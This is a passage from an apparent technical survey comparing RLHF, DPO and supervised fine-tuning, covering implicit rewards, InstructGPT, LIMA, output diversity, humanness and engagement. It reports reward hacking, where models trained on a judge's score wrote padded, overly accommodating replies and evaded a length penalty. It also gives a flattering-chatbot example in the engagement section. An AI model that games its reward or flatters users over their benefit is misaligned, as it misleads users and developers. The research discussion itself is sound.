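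RLHF differs from ordinary supervised fine-tuning because it uses comparisons instead of example replies and because the policy learns from replies it generates itself. Only the gains from the second difference can be attributed to reinforcement learning. Fitting the policy directly to comparisons helps separate the effects of the two differences.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best-known method of this kind. Its loss follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, $\pi^* = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$. Solving this for the reward gives

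$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. This is convenient because $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible replies, which is too expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues substituted the rest of the expression into the reward model's loss, with the current policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$. They call $s = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ the implicit reward of a reply. If $s_w$ is the implicit reward of the preferred reply and $s_l$ that of the other one, the loss for the pair is

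$$-\log \sigma(s_w - s_l).$$

Suppose the reference model gives "Good luck! Which route are you taking?" a probability of 1% and "Good luck!" a probability of 4%, and a labeler prefers the question. Training starts with a policy identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training moves both probabilities to 2%, the question becomes twice as likely and the plain reply half as likely. With $\beta = 0.5$, the implicit rewards are now 0.35 and −0.35. These rewards imply that 67% of people would prefer the question, and the loss falls to 0.41.

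If 90% of labelers prefer the question to the plain reply, the average loss is lowest when the odds of the question against the plain reply are 81 times those under the reference model. The best RLHF policy for a reward model that fits the same labelers has the same odds.

DPO is much simpler than PPO and takes less compute. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as earlier methods on summaries and single replies in dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

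However, the loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. If both fell to 0.2% in the example, the loss would still be 0.41, and the missing probability would go to replies that no labeler had compared. In RLHF, the policy would produce some of those replies during training and the reward model would score them.

### The same comparisons used in two ways

Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF reach the same policy under ideal conditions, mainly that training finds the exact optimum and that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions. They also test whether the two methods agree in practice, using the Reddit posts and human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected for summarization.

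For the direct method, they applied DPO to the human comparisons. For the online method, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons and had the policy write 25 summaries of each post. They then applied DPO to pairs made up of the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest for each post. The online method is a simple form of reinforcement learning, since the policy learns from its own scored summaries. Both methods used the same loss, starting model, settings and number of updates.

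With GPT-4o as the judge, the online method's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and this gap stayed about the same with smaller portions of the training data. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with DPO, without any new human judgments.

*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found more mixed results on HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons of an assistant's replies in conversation. As DPO moved the policy away from the reference model, the policy kept getting better at ranking unseen pairs, but its win rate against the reference model rose and then fell. With GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, the win rate rose throughout the range tested. But while the policies were close to the reference model, DPO had the higher win rate at the same KL divergence. Direct training on human comparisons may therefore be the better choice for a small change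 to a chatbot.

### Why judging may be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues consider several explanations for the online method's advantage and find problems with most of them. One is that feedback on the policy's own replies is more useful. But this feedback comes from a reward model trained on the old comparisons, which leaves the source of the extra benefit unexplained.

Another possible explanation for the gap is that DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference model on replies outside the data. This probably contributes, but earlier work found that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap.

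Extra samples could also make it easier to find a good policy even if they contain no new information, just as a few more filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier. To test this, the researchers nearly tripled the online training data by adding prompts, but the win rate barely changed.

Reward models might also benefit more than policies from varied data. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment using GPT-4o labels on pairs of summaries from a single model. Online training still improved the DPO-trained policy.

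They did find that reward models performed better than the implicit rewards of DPO policies, both at judging unseen comparisons and at choosing the best of several new summaries. This needs explaining, since both started from the same network and learned from the same data.

They favor the explanation that judging a reply is easier to learn than writing one, a difference computer scientists call a generation–verification gap. Checking a finished Sudoku takes a minute, while solving it may take an hour. Similarly, a judge of summaries might need to learn only a few general properties, while a writer has to choose every word. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, so a limited set of comparisons may be enough to learn a good reward model but not a good policy. Reinforcement learning then needs to search only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward,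 whereas DPO searches among all policies.

If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. In one, the summaries were only two words long, so there was little writing to learn. Online training improved the DPO policy's win rate by only about one percentage point. In the other, the measure of quality was ROUGE-L, the overlap with a particular reference summary. A perfect judge would have to know the reference for every post, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online training brought no improvement, although another round of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, which shows there was room to improve.

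Both tests support the explanation, but each changed more than the difficulty of judging. Two-word summaries may be so alike that no method could gain much. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had no access to the reference summaries of new posts, so its scores may just have been inaccurate. The researchers say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

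### Judging without being able to write

Other experiments confirm that a separate reward model is usually more accurate than the implicit reward. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compared the two using models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and found that the implicit reward consistently did worse. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that a separate model also matched the true preference probabilities more closely.

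*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that a DPO policy does not have to learn to write good replies in order to judge them, so such a requirement cannot explain the difference. Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer once in a million attempts. With $\beta = 0.5$, the implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin of 1 even if the policy gives a correct answer only about seven times in a million.

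They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. After training on pairs of correct and incorrect routes, the implicit reward picked the correct one in 99.3% of unseen pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. Yet the policy behind the implicit reward could not produce any correct routes.

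Razin and colleagues attribute the implicit reward's weakness to its dependence on particular tokens. If training raises the reward of "Which route are you taking?", the reward of "What path are you going up?" may stay the same or even fall. A separate reward model uses the network's internal representation of the whole reply, which can be similar for both questions. In tests with six models, the implicit reward was less accurate when the researchers paraphrased or translated the replies. On mathematics and code, it did about as well as the separate model or better.

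This weakens Swamy and colleagues' explanation of why DPO policies are poorer judges, but the practical problem remains. In the Hamiltonian experiment, an extreme case, the policy learned from comparisons to judge routes but not to produce them. Reinforcement learning could not have helped it much either, because a policy that never finds a correct route is never rewarded for one. In dialogue, a policy can usually find good replies, and the same reply can be worded in many ways. If Razin and colleagues are right, a separate reward model should be especially useful there.

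### InstructGPT

The historical test of RLHF on a general assistant is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 in 2022. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, about 40 contractors wrote example replies to about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning and ranked model replies to 33,000 prompts for the reward model. PPO used another 31,000 prompts that needed no labels. Most prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. In the reward model's data, only 8.4% of prompts were chat, while 45.6% asked for generated text, such as a story.

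Labelers preferred the replies of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of a model of the same size with only supervised fine-tuning 73% of the time. They preferred InstructGPT's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had some worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. A separate group of labelers who had not produced any training data had similar preferences.

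The SFT model itself came out ahead of GPT-3, with or without examples in the prompt, so demonstrations and RLHF both helped. On other measures, the two stages had very different effects. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives these results:

| | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up facts (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
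| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

The figures for made-up facts come from closed-domain tasks, in which the reply should contain only information from the prompt, as in a summary. The paper also gives a slightly higher rate for InstructGPT, 21%, but by either figure it makes up facts about half as often as GPT-3. The demonstrations account for all of this improvement, since RLHF more than doubled the SFT model's rate. The demonstrations also account for nearly all of the reduction in toxicity. On TruthfulQA, however, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the improvement came from RLHF, which doubled the score after supervised fine-tuning had slightly lowered it.

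The instructions to labelers may partly explain the increase in invented facts. The researchers told labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user over other aims during training, but to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The reward model may therefore have learned to accept some invented facts that made a reply seem more helpful.

RLHF also made the model worse than GPT-3 on some standard benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. Adding some ordinary next-token training on pretraining text to the PPO updates greatly reduced these declines and hardly affected labelers' preferences. The final InstructGPT model was therefore still trained partly to maximize likelihood during its reinforcement-learning stage.

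The win rate of 73% over the SFT model reflects additional data as well as reinforcement learning, because InstructGPT also learned from the rankings of replies to 33,000 prompts. The SFT model benefited from these rankings only indirectly, when the researchers used the reward model to choose which version of the SFT model to keep. They trained the SFT model for 16 passes over the examples. Its loss on unseen examples stopped improving after one pass, but further training still raised its human ratings.

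The choice of examples also made a large difference within supervised training. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Both models won less than 30% of comparisons with the SFT model, which was trained on only 13,000 prompts of the kind customers sent.

### A thousand good examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 examples, without any preference training. Three quarters of the examples came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 in the style of a helpful assistant.

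Raters then compared LIMA's replies to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA at least as good as DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. The rate was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 machine-written examples.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. They call this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is right, a few good examples should be enough for this later training. Their results on conversation fit this view. LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no multi-turn conversations, but it could still hold one coherently, and adding 30 handwritten conversations made it much better at this.

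The comparison with RLHF is weaker than it looks. The figures count ties in LIMA's favor, so GPT-4's reply was strictly better 57% of the time. The rival models also differed from LIMA in size and pretraining, and Zhou and colleagues did not test whether RLHF would have improved LIMA. Training on examples can also leave gaps in a model's behavior. Only 13 of LIMA's examples dealt with harmful requests, and it responded safely to 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent.

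Human preferences also influenced LIMA's training, because each Stack Exchange answer had to be the top answer to its question and have a score of at least 10 from the site's users. LIMA is therefore good evidence that selecting examples carefully can replace much of preference training, but not that preferences are unnecessary. The researchers also had to select the final model by reading its replies, because perplexity did not correlate with their quality.

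According to *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), later work has largely confirmed that fine-tuning mostly changes style, but reasoning ability may be less superficial.

### Evidence from puzzles

In 2025, researchers argued over whether models learn general skills from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or only memorize their examples. Most of the evidence comes from puzzles with a checkable answer. In one card game, the model has to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training but have other values in the test. Chu and colleagues summed up their results as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" because supervised models failed when the rules changed in this way, while models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) did better.

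Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure and looked for its cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which they renamed the moves. In one test, they gave the models the new rules but scored the answers by the old ones. The Sokoban models did nearly as well as in the original game, so they had evidently learned to ignore the instructions, which had never varied in training. Models trained on examples with varied rules learned to follow new ones. Adding worked reasoning to the examples also helped with harder puzzles, such as making 24 from five cards. With both changes, supervised training matched or beat reinforcement learning.

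However, the researchers produced the examples with worked reasoning by training another model on each puzzle with reinforcement learning and keeping only its correct answers. Their result shows that a model can learn a general skill by imitation, but producing the examples still took reinforcement learning.

In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) followed two models through supervised training and reinforcement learning on the card game. The table shows the models' success rates when jacks, queens and kings counted as 11, 12 and 13 instead of 10.

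| | Best point during SFT | End of SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama model | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen model | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |

Reinforcement learning recovered most or all of the performance under new rules that the models had lost late in supervised training, but neither model exceeded its earlier peak. If supervised training went on too long, reinforcement learning could no longer recover the loss. Stopping supervised training early would have worked at least as well for the new rules, though the models were less accurate under the original rules at that point.

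These results do not transfer directly to dialogue. Reinforcement learning is likely to be more reliable on puzzles, because a program can check whether a calculation makes 24, while a reward model has to estimate whether people will like a reply. Writing ideal examples is also harder in dialogue because there is no single correct answer. The benefit of varied prompts probably carries over, since Zhou and colleagues found that more varied prompts improved an assistant's replies, while adding more examples alone did not.

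Developers are also combining the two methods more often, as Jiang and colleagues found in a survey of applications published from 2023 to 2025.

### Comparing methods at equal labeling cost

None of these experiments shows whether a developer with a fixed budget for human labor should spend it on example replies or comparisons. Suppose writing a good reply takes 15 minutes and ranking several model replies takes 5. At these invented rates, the rankings for InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts would have taken as much labor as 11,000 more example replies, enough to nearly double the data for supervised fine-tuning. Nobody knows how much of the 73% win rate would have remained against an SFT model trained on the larger set.

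Rafailov and colleagues note that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Comparisons may also stay useful for longer, because labelers can recognize a better reply than they could write. Demonstrations are still better for teaching replies that the model almost never produces.

A fair test would start several copies of the same model with the same prompts, labelers and labeling budget. One copy would spend the whole budget on example replies, and the others would spend part of it on comparisons between replies. Of these, one would train on the comparisons with DPO, another would use them to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, and a third could use the reward model only to choose among its own candidate replies, much as LaMDA improved its replies without reinforcement learning. New raters would then judge all the copies' replies, with a correction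 for length. The researchers would also have to report the cost of computation, since reinforcement learning could make better use of the labeling budget and still cost more overall.

The test should vary the number of comparisons and include whole conversations. If Swamy and colleagues are right, the advantage of online training over DPO should disappear once there are enough comparisons to train the policy directly. They also expect the advantage to be larger in conversations with many turns, where planning a good reply is harder, but their experiments covered only summaries.

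## Humanness

Researchers who call a chatbot humanlike may mean that its replies match the distribution of human replies, so that it says each thing as often as people do. They may mean that raters judge its replies humanlike, as some did with BlenderBot's, even if the raters know a machine wrote them. Or they may mean that people mistake the chatbot for a person.

Suppose when a friend texts "How was your weekend?", 60% of people answer "fine thanks", 30% answer "my sister's dog ate my shoe" and 10% misread the question and answer "tuesday". Raters who see one reply at a time call "fine thanks" humanlike 80% of the time, the dog story 95% and "tuesday" 30%. In a separate test, a judge sees a chatbot's reply next to a real person's and picks the one that seems more human, or chooses at random if they are identical. The table compares three chatbots, with invented numbers.

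| Chatbot | Matches human replies | Rated humanlike | Picked over a real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies people exactly | Yes | 80% | 50% |
| Always tells the dog story | No | 95% | 85% |
| Always says "No weekends for chatbots, sadly. Did you get out?" | No | 85% | 0% |

The chatbot that copies people exactly gets the lowest rating because real people sometimes send dull or puzzling messages. The chatbot that tells the dog story beats a real person whenever the person says anything else, which is 70% of the time, and it wins half of the ties. But two friends who compared the messages it sent them would immediately realize it was a chatbot. The chatbot that mentions being a chatbot writes in a humanlike manner, but nobody mistakes it for a person.

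### Meena

Meena, Google's 2020 chatbot, is the strongest case for likelihood training. Adiwardana and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each reply made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would fit many other conversations, while a reply about Roger Federer is specific. The sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) is the mean of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

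The question about specificity is meant to catch evasive chatbots. The researchers built one, GenericBot, that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft. None of GenericBot's replies were specific, so its SSA was only 35%, while DialoGPT's was 51%. Across several chatbots and people, SSA correlated closely with workers' direct judgments of whether replies looked humanlike.

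The researchers then trained many versions of Meena, varying the size and design of the network and the length of training. They asked workers to chat with each version about anything they liked for at least 14 turns. Versions with lower perplexity had higher SSA, with an R² of 0.93, so a straight line accounts for 93% of the variation in SSA between versions. On a fixed set of 1,477 conversation openings, the R² was 0.94. The version with the lowest perplexity, 10.2, reached an SSA of 72%. People talking to each other scored 86%, and the best older chatbots in the comparison scored 56%.

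This is good evidence against the strong claim that lower perplexity does not improve conversation. But all the versions shared the same kind of training data, the same objective and the same decoding rule, so the correlation does not show how well perplexity would rank them against a model trained on preferences. It also cannot show what happens below a perplexity of 10.2. Adiwardana and colleagues suggest that lower perplexity could raise SSA to the human level, but say it is unclear whether the trend will continue.

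Sampling and filtering also affect SSA, despite its high correlation with perplexity. Changes to both raised SSA from 72% to 79% in the full version of Meena, halfway to the human score, without any improvement in perplexity. Restricting sampling to the 40 most probable tokens and adjusting its randomness raised SSA to 74%. Removing replies that repeated an earlier turn, a problem in about a third of conversations, added the rest of the gain. The 72% score already included about 10 points from drawing 20 candidate replies and keeping the most probable one, instead of drawing just one. Drawing 400 made the replies less sensible. With beam search, the same model answered a question about why it liked the ocean with variations on "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean."

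SSA measures how often replies are sensible and specific, two qualities of humanlike replies, rather than how closely a chatbot resembles a person. People's replies were sensible 97% of the time and specific 75% of the time, which averages to 86%. A chatbot whose replies were always both would score 100% but be less like a person than one that scored 86%. The workers knew they were talking to a chatbot, so the study does not show how often people would have mistaken Meena for a person.

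### Predicting the next line of a conversation

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) compares likelihood training with training on rewards from a learned judge. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce the next line in dialogues from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations written by people.

In one version, the model wrote 16 candidate replies, and another copy of the same Qwen model compared each one with the real reply. It gave up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the information. The dialogue model then learned from these scores with GRPO. In another version, the researchers used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the real replies. They also tried both approaches with a model that wrote out its reasoning before replying.

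Reasoning complicates likelihood training because the data contain replies but no reasoning. If $z$ is the reasoning, the probability of the real reply $y$ is an average over everything the model might have written first, which is too much to compute. The researchers instead maximized a lower bound:

$$\log p(y \mid x) \geq \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\left[\log p(y \mid x, z)\right].$$

Training on this bound raises the probability of the real reply after each sampled piece of reasoning, as in supervised training. It also uses a policy gradient to raise the probability of reasoning that helps predict the real reply.

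The researchers measured the average log-probability that each model assigned to real replies it had not seen. Two annotators also compared 100 replies from each model with the real replies, without knowing which was which, and chose the more natural and appropriate one. A model that perfectly imitated human conversation would be chosen about 50% of the time.

| Training | Log-probability of real replies | Wins against real replies |
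|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it, even as the real replies became less probable. The models' failure to win a single comparison suggests that their replies had become worse, which the lower log-probability alone would not prove. The models had learned to write long, overly accommodating monologues, confirm details that nobody had questioned, repeat recent lines and offer alternative replies in parentheses. When the researchers added a reward based on length, the models found other ways to raise their scores.

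The judge's two criteria were part of the problem. A long reply can contain all the information in the real one and much more, and neither criterion measured whether it sounded natural. The researchers had considered scoring style, but even the style scores from Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge, had a correlation of only 0.35 with human ratings. The tricks worked less well on Claude, but it was too expensive to use in training. The very weak KL penalty also contributed to the problem.

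Gandhi and colleagues' experiment shows that a poor reward can ruin a model's humanness, but it does not test RLHF, because no person's preferences went into the reward. Reinforcement learning itself was not the cause, since the model with the best results also used it, learning its reasoning through a policy gradient. With two annotators and 100 replies per model, the difference between 47.25% and 49.75% could easily be due to chance. The study covers only one small model and short conversations, so it is weak evidence about how leading models would respond to the same training.

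### Loss of variety

A model can write natural replies and still differ from people by repeating the same few replies too often. The formula for the best policy implies that RLHF with a weak KL penalty can cause this even when people barely prefer one reply to another. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of two synonyms that people like almost equally. If 52% prefer "big" to "large" and the reference model uses both equally often, the best policy uses "big" 83% of the time with $\beta = 0.05$ and more than 99.9% of the time with $\beta = 0.01$.

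Measurements generally confirm that preference training reduces variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which RLHF with PPO made summaries less varied, both among summaries of the same text and across different texts. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) lists several other studies that found substantial losses of variety despite a KL penalty.

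In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tried to find out which stage of training is responsible for the loss of variety. They sampled 16 replies per prompt from versions of OLMo 3 at each stage, on 15 tasks from mathematics to storytelling, and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety. The Think model reasons before it answers, and the Instruct model answers directly.

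| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Supervised training caused the largest loss of variety in both models. This fits the mathematics of likelihood, because a model that copies narrow data will itself be narrow, and the examples for Think came from only two other language models. The Instruct examples came from more sources, and Instruct kept more of its variety until DPO. The reinforcement-learning stage used answers that a program could check, so its results are weak evidence about RLHF. Models that went straight from pretraining to this kind of reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety.

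Some of the loss of variety is desirable. On one set of programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that less than 10% of the loss remained when they looked only at correct answers, so most of the lost variety had been in errors. The loss is harder to judge in stories. A language model judge chose the final models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories in 16 attempts fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, even though the models used a wider vocabulary. The stories are better individually, but similar enough that someone who reads all 16 can tell the same model wrote them.

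Supervised training does not have to reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that models can be either less or more varied than their target, and that fine-tuning can correct both. A model close enough to the lowest possible likelihood loss cannot be much more or less varied than its target. The examples therefore need to be as varied as the people the model is supposed to resemble.

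*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people directly. Seven base models, and the assistants that developers had made from them, each wrote a user's next message in real conversations. On a measure of similarity between two collections of text, where 1 means indistinguishable, the base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97. The assistants scored substantially lower and wrote less varied messages.

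In one conversation, the user had a private list of wishes for a trip. When the other speaker asked, "Hi, how are you doing today?", the human user and the base model both said they were fine, while the assistant immediately asked for places with outdoor seating and precautions against COVID. The comparison does not isolate the effect of preference training, because the assistants had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. Their behavior may also partly reflect the short instruction to simulate a user, which the base models did not get.

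### Variety on request

A model with one default manner might still be able to adopt others when a user asks. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training also damages this ability. They trained models to always favor one side in everyday decisions where people's values differ, such as whether to put personal choice or the group first. As training continued, the models increasingly took that side by default and became worse at arguing for the other when told to. This happened with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF, and for the last two it was worse when the KL penalty was weaker.

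The models failed mostly because they could no longer recognize which answer matched the requested view, not because they refused to give it. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the ability and left the default mostly unchanged. Dierking and colleagues chose completely one-sided training to make the effect visible, so a commercial assistant trained on many kinds of data should lose less of this ability. Even so, all three methods, including the supervised one that simply maximizes likelihood, can make a model less able to express different people's views.

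### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a judge exchange written messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 284 participants, some psychology students and others paid workers from the website Prolific. In each of 1,023 games, a judge chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes and chose the one they thought was human.

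The researchers gave some of the models a persona prompt with instructions to play a quiet 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture. The instructions were to use some slang, write mostly fewer than five words at a time, leave out the period at the end and avoid showing wide knowledge. The software delayed every machine's messages to imitate reading and typing. The table shows how often judges took the machine for the human.

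| Machine | Students | Prolific workers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Training GPT-4.5 and Llama as assistants evidently had not removed their ability to imitate a person, but they did not do so by default. Models that were given no persona were still instructed to convince the judge that they were human, but GPT-4.5 succeeded half as often in this condition. Jones and Bergen tested no base models, so their results do not show whether preference training made the imitation better or worse. It may have helped, because a model needs to follow instructions well to keep up a persona.

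Judges' expectations also affected the results. ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, did about as well as GPT-4o, partly because some judges thought an AI would not be so rude or sarcastic. Most judges made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions, and only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. When judges explained their choices, they most often mentioned language style. Not knowing something that an AI would know was one of the more reliable signs of a real person.

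Kang and colleagues object that judges would pick a faithful imitation half the time, not about 70% of the time, because its replies would be statistically indistinguishable from people's. A rate well above 50% means that judges could tell the two apart but mislabeled them. The chatbot with the dog story wins 85% of its comparisons for this reason. Jones and Bergen present their test as a measure of whether a machine can stand in for a person unnoticed, and GPT-4.5's 73% is strong evidence that it can in a short chat. However, the typical game had only eight messages, which gave judges little chance to notice a lack of variety.

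Programs can detect differences that human judges may miss. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open-weight models imitate particular users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. When the models had only a description of the user, a trained classifier could tell their replies from human ones with at least 85% accuracy. Adding examples of the user's writing and relevant earlier posts made the replies harder to detect, while further fine-tuning had mixed effects. Base models were generally the hardest to detect, with accuracy between 75% and 85% in the best set-ups. A 70-billion-parameter model was no more humanlike than smaller ones.

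In these set-ups, the replies also became less similar in meaning to what the user actually wrote. Copying a person's style and predicting what that person will say are therefore partly separate skills, even though likelihood training rewards both.

### Humanness as a reward

Likelihood training on human conversations directly trains a model to reply as people do. While the model is still worse than its data, as Meena was, this training also improves its ratings and its ability to pass for a person. These gains end once the model matches its data exactly. In the weekend example, the exact copy cannot be rated above 80% or win more than 50% of comparisons with people.

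If labelers judged humanness, RLHF could produce replies that are rated more humanlike than the exact copy's. Suppose the exact copy is the reference model, the reward is the share of raters who call a reply humanlike, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The best policy then tells the dog story 69% of the time, says "fine thanks" 31% of the time and almost never says "tuesday". Its average rating is 90%, compared with 80% for the exact copy, and it beats a real person in 71% of comparisons. It does this by departing from the distribution of human replies, in which the dog story appears only 30% of the time.

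Labelers usually judge which of an assistant's replies is better, and that may not be the one that sounds more human. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) measured humanlike tone by using GPT-2 to estimate how much more likely a text is after "he said" or "she said" than after "it said". In more than 400,000 examples from preference and usage datasets, people tended to prefer the reply with the less humanlike tone. Participants in a smaller study found phrases such as "happy to help" wordy, and thought it misleading for a machine to say it could imagine a feeling. Cheng and colleagues then used DPO to make a model's tone less humanlike without making its answers worse.

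Tone is only one part of humanness. Cheng and colleagues also found that assistants sound more humanlike than ordinary web text, which they attribute to training after pretraining. But their results suggest that a reward model trained on general preferences would not reliably favor humanlike replies in any of the three senses. A developer who wants an assistant to pass for a person would have to ask for that separately, as Jones and Bergen did with their persona prompt.

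## Engagement

The chatbot replies that earn the best ratings or the longest conversations may not be the ones that help users most. Suppose a user writes, "I'm climbing Ben Nevis in January in my running shoes." A chatbot could reply, "I love your spirit! You'll smash it", and might get a thumbs-up. It could ask whether the user would rather meet a ghost or a wolf at the summit, which might keep the conversation going for another half hour. Or it could explain that the top is icy in January and that running shoes are dangerous there. The user might then close the app in annoyance, but the warning would help them most because it might lead them to buy crampons.

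Engagingness, which raters judge, and engagement, which users show through their behavior, are each different from benefit to the user. The three often go together, since people tend to return to a chatbot that helps them. But developers need something they can measure, and benefit is the hardest of the three to observe.

### Comparing whole conversations

BlenderBot learned only by maximum likelihood, so its ratings show how engaging a chatbot can become without training on human preferences. Roller and colleagues used a test called ACUTE-Eval, in which raters compare two whole conversations and choose the speaker they would rather talk to. Forcing a choice avoids a problem with one-to-seven scales, on which some raters give everyone high marks. The question's wording is the one, of several tried, on which raters agreed most. The test can also reuse old conversations, so Roller and colleagues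 could compare BlenderBot with Meena, which Google never released, by using Meena's published chats.

For small design decisions, the researchers had each version talk to itself and collected about 140 judgments per comparison. With so few judgments, a version has to win about 60% of the time for the result to be unlikely to be chance. For the main results, crowd workers held 100 conversations of at least 14 turns with each model.

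In the self-chats, raters preferred replies of at least 20 tokens 83% of the time. A minimum of 5 tokens made no clear difference (52%), a minimum of 10 was preferred in 68% of comparisons, and a minimum of 40 did about as well as 20. The table shows how often raters preferred BlenderBot in conversations with people. The human conversations in the comparison were between Google employees.

| BlenderBot version | More engaging than Meena | More engaging than people | More human than Meena |
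|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters, no minimum length | 50% | 21% | 46% |
| 2.7 billion, at least 20 tokens | 75% | 49% | 65% |
| 9.4 billion, at least 20 tokens | 67% | 45% | 66% |
| 2.7 billion, at least 20 tokens, unlikelihood training | 64% | 48% | 70% |

The versions in the top two rows have the same parameters and therefore the same perplexity, 8.98, but one does far worse than people and the other does about as well. Their conversation partners wrote 16 tokens per message to the version with the minimum length and 11 to the one without. The longer messages may be a sign of engagement, although people also tend to match the length of the messages they receive.

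The 9.4-billion-parameter model is weaker evidence against likelihood. It had a lower perplexity, 8.59, but lost to the smaller model in a direct comparison, 44% to 56%. Roller and colleagues report neither the number of judgments nor a significance level. If they collected 140, as in the self-chats, chance would produce a gap this large in roughly one test out of six, and they would have needed about 280 for the result to be significant. The larger model also did slightly worse against Meena and against people, but those comparisons used the same conversations with the model, so they don't independently confirm the result. Lower perplexity brought no visible gain in engagingness, but the result doesn't show that it made the chatbot duller.

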